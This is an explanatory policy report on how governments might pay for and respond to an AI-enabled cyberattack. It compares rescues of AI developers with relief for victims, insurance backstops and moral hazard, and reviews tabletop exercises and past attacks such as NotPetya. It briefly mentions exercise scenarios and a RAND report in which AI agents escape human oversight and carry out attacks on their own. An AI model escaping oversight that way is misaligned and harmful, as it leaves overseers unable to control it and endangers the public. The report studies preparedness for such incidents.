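On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres and chips. She spoke of a "backstop", and when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal one for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". She retracted this soon afterwards in a LinkedIn post, writing that the word had "muddied the point" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*).

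Friar had explained that a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more for each dollar of its own. If the government guarantees a $10 billion loan, for example, a bank might charge 5% interest instead of 8%, which saves the borrower $300 million a year. Taxpayers then carry the risk instead of the bank. OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion to finance over eight years and expected to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*.

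David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The country had at least five major frontier model companies, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. He distinguished a company's failure from a catastrophe only a government could handle, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country. In that case, according to the technology site CIOL (2025), he accepted that the state would be an insurer of last resort.

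Altman had already used that phrase in an interview recorded on 17 October and released in the same week as Friar's remarks. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), partly supports his later account. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants, so the question was about accidents. Altman also said that he did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. But nobody mentioned a cyberattack in that exchange, and Altman's examples were "various financial crises and insurance companies screwing things up", so listeners had some reason to hear a hint about bailouts.

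OpenAI was also asking for a different kind of public money. On 27 October it had urged the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres, and to provide grants, loans or loan guarantees to American makers of transformers and other grid equipment (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025). This would be a subsidy for building things, which a government might choose to pay even when there is no crisis. It is neither a rescue nor a response to an attack, although a country with more transformers would recover faster from the opening scenario.

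### Three things a government might pay for

After the attack in the opening scenario, the government could spend money on stopping the attackers, helping the hospitals and other victims, or keeping the AI developer in business.

| | Stopping the attack | Supporting the victims | Saving the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Damage has begun or is about to | An organisation or person has suffered losses | The developer cannot pay its debts |
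| Aim | End the damage and restore services | Keep essential organisations open and cover some losses | Keep the company going |
| Main US legal basis | Grid, disaster and criminal law | Disaster relief, Medicare rules, insurance programmes or a new act | Usually a new act of Congress |
| Speed | Hours to days | Days to months | Days if the law already exists, otherwise weeks or longer |
| Who benefits | Everyone who relies on the service | Patients, customers, workers and the victims' owners | Lenders, shareholders, staff and users |
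| Effect on future risk-taking | Small | Moderate, if victims expect to do without insurance or good security | Large, if lenders expect the government to repay them |

By a simple test, spending is a rescue if the government would have no reason to spend the money had the developer already closed. Loan guarantees for the developer are therefore a rescue, while generators for hospitals are not, because the hospitals would still need them.

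A single payment can both help stop an attack and give the company some income, as when the government pays the developer to search its records for the five attackers' accounts. Whether such a payment is a rescue depends more on its price than on its label. Paying $5 million for a week of engineers' time is a purchase, but paying $5 billion for the same week would effectively be a rescue.

### The tools for a financial rescue

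Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In September 2008 the Fed used this power to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress narrowed the power in 2010. The Fed now needs the treasury secretary's approval and cannot lend to an insolvent company. It also has to open each programme to a broad group of borrowers, which its rules define as at least five eligible participants, instead of helping one company avoid bankruptcy.

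Sacks counted at least five major developers, but a programme for all of them would still not qualify, because each programme must also support a market or part of the financial system, and AI development is neither. The Fed could more plausibly support the bond market as a whole, as it did in 2020, when it bought bonds issued by large companies including Apple. That would help AI companies healthy enough to sell bonds, but not a developer that was running out of cash.

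The Treasury's main tool in 2008 was the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which Congress approved on 3 October with a limit of $700 billion. Most of the money went to banks, usually in exchange for shares. But the Bush and Obama administrations also spent about $80 billion on the car industry, by interpreting "financial institution" broadly, and recovered all but roughly $10 billion. The authority to make new commitments ended in 2010, so a similar rescue of an AI company would need a new law. Congress took about two weeks to pass the 2008 law, during which the House voted it down once and share prices plunged.

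In 2010, Congress created a procedure called orderly liquidation for large financial companies whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally closes failed banks, takes over the company, dismisses the managers responsible for its failure and keeps the essential parts running while it winds up the rest. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses. The Treasury can lend the FDIC money for this, but the FDIC must repay it from the company's assets or by charging other large financial firms.

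Congress designed orderly liquidation for financial firms because they can collapse in a weekend. Their short-term lenders can all demand repayment at once, and trading partners can cancel contracts as soon as a firm files for ordinary bankruptcy, as they did with the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Orderly liquidation lets the FDIC freeze most such contracts for a day and move them to a temporary company. A company generally qualifies only if it earns at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities, which rules out an AI developer. A developer also needs the procedure less, because its users have no deposits to withdraw and a bankruptcy court can let it keep operating.

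### Cases that mix relief and rescue

On 22 September 2001, eleven days after hijackers crashed four airliners, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in compensation, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and limited their liability for the attacks to roughly the insurance they held. The law also created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. The fund paid about $7 billion, and most people who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines.

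Lawsuits could have bankrupted the airlines before most families received anything, so the fund gave families money sooner and removed a threat to the companies. Combining the fund with the rescue also made the rescue hard to vote against. The airlines' compensation covered losses from the government's shutdown of air travel, but it went to strong and weak companies alike. The board that handled the loan guarantees was stricter and refused United Airlines, which went bankrupt in December 2002 but kept flying during the proceedings.

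Medicare's advance payments after the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 are a clearer example of helping victims. The company processed insurance claims for a large share of American hospitals and doctors, many of whom stopped getting paid when its systems went down. Seventeen days after the attack, the agency that runs Medicare began letting them request up to 30 days of payments in advance. It paid out about $3.3 billion and recovered the money from their later claims.

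None of those advances went to Change Healthcare or its owner, UnitedHealth Group, which was very profitable and made its own interest-free loans to the providers. The government did not have to decide who was to blame or whether the company deserved help. It relied on Medicare's existing rules for disrupted payments and on records of each hospital's normal earnings. In the opening scenario, it could do the same for hospitals that cannot send bills, but not for a corner shop, which has no such account with the government.

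Britain helped a single large victim of a cyberattack, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The attack, at the end of August 2025, stopped production for about five weeks. In late September the government agreed to guarantee a commercial loan to the company of up to £1.5 billion, through a scheme meant for exporters. Ministers presented the guarantee as support for the company's suppliers, many of which were small firms with little cash and no other large customer.

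The guarantee was a tool for rescuing companies, used here in a cyber emergency. Jaguar Land Rover belongs to the Indian group Tata, which could have lent it the money, and it reportedly had no cyber insurance. A guarantee for the carmaker helps a supplier only if the carmaker passes on the cash. Advance payments to the suppliers would have been better targeted, but the government would have needed to find hundreds of firms and check their accounts, and it already had a scheme for lending to one big exporter. Other governments with no scheme ready for victims will probably also help the well-known company.

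### Why private insurance runs out

If insurance paid for most of the damage, governments would face less pressure to improvise. But insurers can only cover losses that happen separately. Velasco (2020), writing about the pandemic, explains that an insurer can pay for a scraped car because most of its other customers did not have a collision that day. When a shock hits everyone at once, only the state can pay. A cyberattack can be either kind. Insurers can cover ransomware at one hospital, but a flaw in software that 10,000 companies use is more like a pandemic because it could cause losses at many of them at once.

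Most property and cyber insurance policies exclude war, but it can be unclear whether a cyberattack by a foreign state counts as war. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a warlike act. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion's wording suggested military action and Merck was a civilian company far from the fighting. The two sides later settled.

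Insurers have since rewritten their policies. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly damage a country's ability to function. The opening scenario comes close to that description if a government is behind it. Many policies also exclude losses from a failure of the public electricity or telephone network, so a shop that loses a week's sales in a power cut may receive nothing from its cyber policy, whoever the attackers were.

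Attribution therefore also determines who pays. An insurer may wait months for evidence that a state was responsible before deciding a claim, while the hospital still has to pay its staff. Governments could lend against disputed claims and recover the money when the insurer settles, much as Medicare recovered its advances.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

A public backstop can persuade insurers to sell cover they would otherwise withdraw. Hemenway (2026) recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001. Afterwards, insurers began to exclude it, and builders had trouble getting loans for projects they could not insure. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and commits the Treasury to pay part of any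 very large loss.

Under the terms in force in early December 2026, the Treasury pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the covered types of insurance the year before. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that deductible. For example, if an insurer earned $1 billion in those premiums and an attack cost it $700 million, the insurer would bear the first $200 million, and the Treasury would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million.

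| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million (20% of $1 billion) | $200 million | Nothing |
| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Total | $300 million | $400 million |

Taxpayers may get this money back, because for all but the largest attacks the Treasury has to use surcharges on commercial insurance policies to recover 140% of what it paid. If the $700 million were the whole industry's loss, policyholders would eventually pay $560 million to cover the Treasury's $400 million. The programme then works more like a loan that insured businesses repay together than a gift from taxpayers. The Treasury stops paying when losses reach $100 billion in a year.

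The programme was due to expire at the end of 2027. On 8 December 2026 the House passed a bill to extend it to 2034, which the Senate had approved in September, and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The two chambers had earlier passed versions with different thresholds (Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so the figures in the example may not apply for the whole of the new period.

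The act could cover a cyberattack, because its definition of terrorism includes acts that endanger infrastructure, and the Treasury has treated standalone cyber policies as part of the programme since 2016. But the treasury secretary must certify that the attackers meant to coerce the American public or influence the government. If the five people in the scenario want a ransom, their attack would not qualify and the Treasury would pay nothing, even if the damage were the same. Nobody would know their motive on the first day. No secretary is known to have certified any attack, including the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013.

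The act also does not override ordinary exclusions. A policy that excludes failures of the public grid still excludes them when a terrorist causes the failure. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed the act's renewal but regarded cyber as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

A cyber backstop could instead depend on the amount of damage, regardless of who caused it or why. Insurers could then pay hospitals without waiting for intelligence agencies to identify the attacker. This could be expensive, because ransomware is much more common than terrorism and the Treasury might have to pay every year. A high damage threshold would avoid most of that cost. The government could also require companies to meet basic security standards before buying cover, which should prevent many claims.

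### What the nuclear industry pays for

Cowen's comparison with nuclear power needs a correction. The US government insured reactors heavily when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, because private insurers would not cover enough. Today the operators of commercial plants pay for nearly all of the scheme. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of up to roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

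This arrangement gives each owner a reason to care how well competitors run their plants, since it might have to pay for their accidents, and American operators do inspect one another. AI developers that shared the cost of one another's disasters might likewise be quicker to pass on warnings about banned customers. Victims would also have a definite source of money and would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

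Raising $16 billion would be harder in the AI industry, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. Five companies would owe $3.2 billion each, which they could probably raise in a good year, but perhaps not after a crash in AI shares. It is also obvious which company is responsible for a reactor accident, whereas the attackers in the scenario might use two hosted models and an open-weight one in the same week. The limit on liability is also a subsidy. If an attack did $100 billion of damage, others would bear $84 billion of it, so developers would have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

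### Who takes more risk when the government pays?

Economists call this problem moral hazard: people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Judge (2019) explains in *Guarantor of Last Resort* that creditors who expect the government to protect them have little incentive to monitor their bank, so the bank can gamble with their money. But Judge adds that a government cannot credibly promise never to help, because in a panic one failure causes others, and preventing the first may be the cheapest way to stop the rest.

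The expectation of a rescue can do harm even if the government never passes a law or makes a payment. If lenders believe that Washington would rescue a large AI developer, they will charge it less interest today. The developer then gets the benefit Friar described, and the government cannot charge a fee for it. Smaller competitors that nobody expects the government to save would pay more to borrow.

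Critics of the AI industry therefore want the government to rule out bailouts early. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) points out that AI companies will attract nearly $1 trillion of investment this year, much of it through complicated debts that hide who would lose money if the projects failed. He compares this with the housing boom before 2008 and wants Congress to rule out a taxpayer-funded rescue. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule one out "under any circumstance". In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, two of its staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), argue that voters in a crisis need to see public servants putting them ahead of people who are already rich. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now for the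 demands that will follow a collapse.

The critics are right that shareholders who expected to keep the profits should bear the losses. But as Judge points out, a vote in 2026 does not bind the Congress that has to deal with a crash in 2028, and lenders know it. In *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, Marcus wrote that a tweet about the economy just weeks after Sacks's promise already seemed to lay the groundwork for a bailout.

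Schiff's other proposal, that regulators should reduce the risks at banks and pension funds before a crisis, may do more than the promise not to bail out AI companies. If AI companies default, their lenders could be the first to ask for help, and the government already has the tools to help banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its shareholders lost their money, but the government protected every depositor, including technology companies with many millions in their accounts. A president could keep the promise and still rescue the AI companies' lenders. Limits on how much a bank can lend to the industry would make such a rescue less likely.

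Helping the victims of an attack can also create moral hazard, though less than rescuing a company in financial trouble. A manufacturer that saw Britain help Jaguar Land Rover might decide that cyber insurance is a waste of money. But a hospital is unlikely to leave its records unprotected in the hope of a Medicare advance that it must repay within months. Governments can limit moral hazard by lending money instead of giving it and by attaching security conditions to later payments. Withholding the first week's help from a hospital because it had neglected its updates would make little sense, since its patients had no control over its software.

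### If the attack ruins a developer that defenders need

The hardest decision comes when a rescue might also help stop the attack. Suppose the hospitals and power companies in the scenario sue the developer whose model the attackers used. The law is unsettled on whether a developer is liable for criminals' misuse of its model, but the developer's customers leave anyway, and its lenders refuse to renew loans due this month. Security firms at hundreds of hospitals are using the same model to look for the intruders, and they will lose access to it if the developer cannot pay for its servers on Friday.

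According to Sacks's argument, the defenders would use another company's model, which is often realistic. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the best models perform much alike and that open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind. A developer's model may be irreplaceable for only a few months, so any emergency support could last only that long.

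Switching to another developer's model still takes time. A security firm may have built its tools around one model and tested it on hospital equipment, and the other developers may lack the spare computing capacity for a rush of new users. If OpenAI's campaign to equip defenders with AI succeeds, essential services will depend even more on particular companies. Sacks's reasoning also assumes that one developer fails while the rest stay solvent. If a crash in AI investment coincided with a cyberattack, several might run out of money in the same month.

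Some writers go further and see the leading developers as nearly indispensable. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, describes how OpenAI's deals with governments, chip makers and companies across the economy had begun to make its failure feel unthinkable. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thought a government backstop "not as insane as it sounds" if the United States really regards AI competition with China as a matter of survival. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, quotes that view but rejects it. He argues that technology companies are mostly groups of talented people, and that when one fails, its people usefully move to others.

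Albergotti is probably right over a period of several years. But in the week of an attack, it would be dangerous for the company's staff to scatter, because they know how to search the developer's records and keep its safeguards working. They also guard the model's weights. If security staff leave because they aren't being paid, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group might steal the model, and the developer could then no longer switch it off. That would be a good reason for the government to spend money quickly, whether or not the company deserves to survive.

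The government can keep the model running without rescuing the company's owners. Its first option is to buy the access to the model that defenders need. If running the whole company costs $2 billion a month and defenders account for 5% of the model's use, their share is about $100 million a month. The actual cost would be higher, because the developer needs a full security team even if only defenders use the model, but it would still be far less than paying off all the company's debts.

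If that is not enough, the developer can file for bankruptcy and keep operating, as United did. The filing pauses most lawsuits and stops suppliers from cancelling contracts over old debts, though the company must pay for any new computing it uses. The government could lend it money for a few months under court supervision. This loan would normally be repaid before older debts, and shareholders come last. A regulator's order to restrict the model would generally stay in force, because bankruptcy does not suspend the government's power to protect public safety.

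A government loan that keeps the developer's model available for future patients could reduce what patients already harmed by the attack receive. A hospital suing the developer is an unsecured creditor, and the government's new loan is repaid before the hospital's claim. Congress could avoid this by creating a separate fund for victims, as it did in 2001, and by making the developer's old owners and lenders contribute to it.

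Lawmakers faced a similar choice in 1971, when the British engine maker Rolls-Royce collapsed and nearly bankrupted the American aircraft maker Lockheed. Both companies were important to their countries' air forces. Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed after a Senate vote of 49 to 48. Lockheed repaid the banks, the government earned fees, and the shareholders kept their company. Britain nationalised Rolls-Royce's engine business and left the car business to be sold separately. This cost more public money at first, but it saved the business the air force needed without committing the government to save the rest.

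Schneier and Sanders propose something like the British approach for AI. If markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the government to turn the companies' research into public laboratories and run their computing like a water or electricity utility. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. In the long term, this would give the public the benefits it has paid for. During an attack it would be risky, because the engineers whom defenders need could resign immediately. A government that both owned and regulated a model would also have less reason to admit that its safeguards had failed.

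Officials can make a rescue less likely by finding out beforehand which defenders depend on which model. A hospital's security firm could hold accounts with two developers and practise switching between them. The government could also require each developer to arrange for another company to run its models for approved defenders if the developer runs out of money. That company would need a protected copy of the weights or a quick way to receive one. Either gives thieves another target, so the government would be wise to limit the arrangement to the few models that defenders could not replace within a week.

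## What do exercises and past attacks show about how well governments respond?

Governments can rehearse such decisions before an attack in table-top exercises, which don't involve real networks. The organisers describe an invented crisis to officials, who discuss what they would do and then hear what happens next. No AI-enabled attack has yet caused a national catastrophe, so most of the evidence on how well governments respond comes from these exercises and from earlier cyberattacks that used little or no AI.

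### An attack with no known attacker

Starting in the spring of 2025, the American research institute RAND ran the same exercise four times in two months. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them researchers, took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. In the scenario, described by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar reports were arriving from other countries. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

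Halfway through the exercise, the scenario jumped forward a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The first half is more relevant to misuse, because the players had to act without knowing whether people were behind the attack.

The players hesitated most over whom to blame. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive measures.

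Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list names whole industries, so it was little help in choosing between individual sites, such as two substations. They also lacked clear legal authority over hospitals.

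The players also wanted people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and many pointed out that most of those people work for private companies. One group realised that it might have no way to communicate that it could trust. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous or leave them alone in case the recovery depended on them.

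RAND's series also includes ten exercises on a biological crisis, with 119 players in total. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups trying to misuse them, a choice officials would also face in a cyberattack.

### When the government has backed the developer

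Working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, RAND Europe ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of their country's cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for a large number of cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer. Later, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

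Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. The American six-level scale would not fully solve this problem, because officials would still have to decide when to count separate incidents together. A threshold for the combined total, such as a set number of hospitals losing a critical system within 48 hours, would be more useful.

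The officials also hesitated to act against the developer, because restricting FlowGPT would have damaged an important national business and meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it backed. The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to share. One remedy they discussed was to use public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that the US government build up its own AI expertise.

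The open-weight model removed most of this leverage, so protecting the victims' systems became more important. But the officials did not know how exposed those systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. They found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad public warning. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants also had to weigh sharing intelligence only with a few trusted allies against sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries.

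RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already identified some of these gaps, including the lack of clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report covers AI systems that escape human oversight, but several of its recommendations apply equally well to misuse. It recommends that developers rehearse how they would escalate a problem, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. An employee who sees criminals using a model to attack power companies needs the same protection as one who sees the model acting on its own.

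### An AI playing the attacker

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government in an exercise set during a Taiwan crisis in the summer of 2027. A custom AI agent, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

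The US players spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the players strengthened the main transport hubs, it kept attacking ports but also attacked the commercial software that connects shippers with the military. In the last round it attacked undefended AI scheduling tools, trying to corrupt the information people used to make decisions.

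The rules made some of this likely. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets, an attacker who could see this would need five tokens to win a target and could win four of them. The exercise is therefore better evidence about which targets the players overlooked than about how long a port would stay closed.

The players also had to decide how closely to work with the companies that run the infrastructure, according to Defense One (2026). The organisers asked reporters to leave so the players could speak candidly, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they handled that question. CSIS concludes that Congress should pay for more exercises with AI attackers. That recommendation is reasonable, though CSIS runs such exercises itself.

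### What a role-play can prove

When officials in an exercise ask for a plan or a piece of information and nobody can supply it, the exercise shows that it is missing, but not that having it would have helped. In RAND's exercise, the players wanted faster attribution, but no group received it, so nobody knows whether it would have led to better decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with faster attribution available. If otherwise similar groups then made better choices, the case for funding attribution would be stronger.

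The organisers also influence what the players worry about. All four groups in RAND's exercise discussed attribution, which is unsurprising because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and included attribution among the decisions to discuss. One group's worry about communications may be more informative because the players seem to have raised it themselves. The European scenario made the developer a national favourite, so it can show how officials reason about such a conflict but not how often they would face one.

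Finally, participants in a discussion-based exercise don't have to make their plans work. A minister can announce that hospitals will switch to backup systems, and the scenario continues as if they had. In a live exercise, a hospital might discover that its backup was six months old or that the only person with the password was on holiday. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose such problems. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, took a step in this direction in a February 2025 exercise, described in its *AI & Cyber* (2025). The organisers didn't tell players that the attackers had gained access to an airport's systems before play began, which put the players in the same position as real investigators when an intruder has been inside a network for weeks.

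### Planning for many scenarios at once

An exercise usually tests one scenario, and the next crisis will probably be different. From 2008 to 2020, Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk and planned for one, but those plans did not anticipate how COVID-19 would spread through people without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments adopt a method defence planners have long used and identify the abilities they would need across many possible crises, without trying to predict which will happen.

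The scenarios start from four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and excessive concentration of power. Each kind has three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations per kind. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person approves the important steps. In the opening scenario, the harm is intentional and people approve the main steps. Changing one feature at a time produces an accident, an attack by autonomous agents, or an attack with a model that anyone can download.

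The planners then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with the thing it acts on, such as "contain" with "deployment". They rate each capability on five criteria for every scenario. As an illustration, the table applies the criteria to a government's ability to cut off a hosted model on the Monday of the opening scenario.

| Criterion | Question | Cutting off the attackers' hosted model |
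|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Doubtful, since investigators must first find out which model the attackers are using |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | No, because victims can still remove the intruders |
| Effectiveness | Would it have a negligible, partial or major effect? | Partial, as malware already in place keeps running |
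| Externalities | Would the harm it causes be low, significant or severe? | Significant, if defenders lose the model too |

A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it applies, is at least partly effective and causes no severe harm. Cutting off the model passes this rule but fails a stricter one that counts only capabilities with a major effect. Both rules use the same ratings, so ministers who disagree about how much risk to accept do not have to redo them.

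In the pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the strict one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model rose to first place with 32%. So coordination is often useful but seldom decides the outcome, and even containment is decisive in less than a third of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

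They also compared how often a capability was needed with how often a government could improvise it. The gap was 36% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological threats, 57% for concentrations of power and 62% for loss of control. The gap is probably smallest for cyberattacks because governments already have police, cyber agencies and emergency planners who can deal with part of an attack.

These numbers come only from a trial of the method. The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and did not measure what any real government can do. A full assessment would need thousands of judgements from outside experts. Even then, a high rating would not mean that a country had the capability, so officials would still need to test it.

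### Four past attacks

Real attacks are better evidence than exercises of what governments can do under pressure, but nobody can rerun an attack to see what would have happened without a particular decision.

| Attack | Began | Main victims | Length of the main disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 April 2007 | Government, banking and news websites | About three weeks, on and off |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Organisations in Ukraine and multinational companies | Days to weeks, and longer for some |
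| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | Six days, with longer local shortages |
| Costa Rica | 17 April 2022 | Almost 30 government institutions | About two months |

### Estonia: contacts mattered more than powers

The attack on Estonia came after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Attackers used hijacked computers around the world to flood Estonian websites with traffic until the sites stopped responding. The attack mattered more than it would have in most countries at the time because Estonians already did nearly all their banking online.

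Estonia's national cyber response team, which was only a year old, worked with banks and internet companies to filter out the hostile traffic. Some organisations temporarily blocked connections from abroad, which let most Estonians use their services again but shut out customers in other countries. To stop the traffic closer to its source, the team needed foreign network operators to act quickly on its requests. By luck, several well-known internet engineers were in Tallinn for a conference that May and could vouch for the team. Those contacts probably shortened the disruption more than any legal power could have.

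Estonia's government did not declare a state of emergency during the 2007 cyberattacks. *Cyberattacks as Grounds for the Declaration of a State of Emergency* (Dacar, 2025) credits the country's cyber defences and international cooperation with limiting the damage. The criminal investigation came too late to help, and Russia refused to assist it. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a student it fined in January 2008. NATO opened a cyber defence centre in Tallinn later that year, which was useful for research and training but came too late to help the banks attacked in 2007.

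### NotPetya: the fix came first

The attackers behind NotPetya hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It disrupted hospitals, power companies, airports, banks and card payments in Ukraine, which makes it the closest precedent for the opening scenario. It also spread through the internal networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

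The action that did most to limit the harm from NotPetya was Microsoft's release of a Windows fix in March 2017, three months before the attack. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that the NSA had known about for years and used for spying. The agency reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw after losing control of its hacking tool. An earlier warning would have given everyone more time. WannaCry exploited the same flaw in May and disrupted British hospitals, but many organisations still had not installed the fix when NotPetya arrived six weeks later. NotPetya also stole passwords, so one unprotected computer could infect others that had the fix.

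The malware spread too fast for any government to do much to stop it, crippling the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. On 4 July, a week after the first attack, Ukrainian police seized the servers of M.E.Doc's maker and said that they had stopped a second. If so, the raid prevented a lot of damage, though it came too late for the original victims. Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia's military in February 2018, and American sanctions followed in March. By then, the victims had done most of their recovery work.

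This suggests that RAND's players may have given too much weight to attribution. Ukraine's hospitals and Maersk's engineers could rebuild their computers without knowing which government was responsible. Seizing the servers required tracing the malware's route, which investigators did within days, but not identifying the people who sent it. A president considering military retaliation needs much stronger proof than a police officer looking for the infected update.

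### Colonial Pipeline: getting fuel to people another way

The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. They encrypted files on the company's office computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but the decryption tool the criminals supplied was so slow that Colonial relied partly on its own backups. Dacar notes that the pipeline stayed closed for six days.

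Federal officials made it easier to deliver fuel by other routes, but they did not operate the pipeline or order it to restart. On 9 May, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on drivers' working hours for fuel deliveries in 17 states and Washington, DC. The Environmental Protection Agency then suspended some rules on fuel blends, and the government let a foreign-owned ship carry fuel between American ports. These measures probably eased the shortages, but trucks and ships could not fully replace the pipeline.

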